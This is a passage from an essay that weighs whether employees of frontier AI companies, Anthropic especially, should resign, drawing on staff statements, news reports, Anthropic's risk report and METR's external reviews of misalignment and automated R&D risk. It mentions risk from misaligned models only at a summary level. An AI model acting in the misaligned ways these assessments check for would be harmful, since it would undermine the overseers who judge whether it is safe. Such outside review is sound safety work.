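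Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, publicly confirmed some of this while remaining at the company. Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. These statements weaken the claim that AI staff don't share their critics' beliefs. Senior staff who stay have to rely on the other defence, that their work makes things better. This defence is easier for Hubinger and Marks to make, because they work on safety, than it would have been for Coxon, whose research made models more capable.

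*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged in the days after Coxon's resignation and grew further when the companies' own chief executives called for a slowdown. The hundredth such resignation would probably attract less notice. Staff can also speak up without leaving, as more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies did in July when they signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

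Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The Axios report is based on more than two dozen sources, which can't show what share of the staff agree but do make the danger more credible, because these people know the models or the internal debates about them.

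Both sides can use this news. If nobody knows how to control the strongest models, the people who answer "no" look right about the companies' prospects, but the companies also need safety researchers more than ever. The news also weakens the idea that an employee can avoid the danger by working only on internal models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

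The evidence on whether insiders can slow a company down is mixed. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a model to allow for more security. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite its chief executive's calls to slow down. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best alternative and still not be good enough. An applicant therefore can't establish that Anthropic is safe just by showing that it is safer than its rivals.

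### What outside reviewers found

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in October.

For someone choosing a job, the reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much damage, an engineer who makes them more capable is helping to remove the main protection, and safety researchers have to build a replacement. More capable models are less of a worry if the risk is low because alignment training and safeguards work well.

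METR's review was independent, but it only partly meets Saunders's test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a section of the report on the benefits of Anthropic's operating at the frontier, so the company has at least addressed benefits as well as risks. To pass the test, it would also have to show that the benefits exceed the risks by a large margin.

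METR had much more access for two assessments published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. An employee may be able to see some of that evidence and so have a better basis than an outsider for judging the company.

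### The industry and the single job

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that people who agree about the danger can still get different answers from the precautionary principle, depending on how many decisions they consider at once. As with Stefánsson's three chemicals, each decision to develop or release a slightly stronger model may fall below a threshold that the whole series exceeds.

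A threshold is hard to defend here, because even a 0.01% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But using expected value instead requires knowing whether a decision raises or lowers the risk, and people disagree about which of these safety jobs do.

Vredenburgh also considers a slower kind of catastrophe, in which governments, armies and businesses come to depend on AI until a shock causes them to fail together. Banks became similarly fragile when they gradually cut their cash reserves before a financial crisis. Engineers who build ordinary AI products might contribute to such a catastrophe, and their contribution would be almost as hard to trace as the programmer's.

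The table applies the features of a clear case to three precautions. The scores are rough judgements.

| | The industry slows the training of stronger models | An engineer leaves a job making models more capable | A researcher leaves a safety job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | Yes | Yes, but her share is small | Yes, but her share is small |
| Credible evidence | Yes | Fairly good that her work speeds up AI | Disputed whether her work adds to the risk |
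| Cheap precaution | For a short delay | Often, if she can find similar work | Often, if she can find similar work |
| No comparable danger on the other side | Disputed, because of lost benefits and companies that don't slow down | Mostly, unless her company is much safer than its rivals | No, because safety work may go undone |
| Prospect of learning by waiting | Yes, if safety research continues | Little | Little, and she loses access to the models |

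The AI industry as a whole poses a severe potential harm, the evidence for that harm is credible, and a delay would offer a good chance to learn more. One person's resignation offers little of that chance, because the remaining staff go on training models. If that person works on safety, it is also unclear whether leaving would reduce the risk at all. The principle therefore supports a slowdown that binds every company much more clearly than it supports any one resignation, and an employee can campaign for such a slowdown whether or not she resigns.
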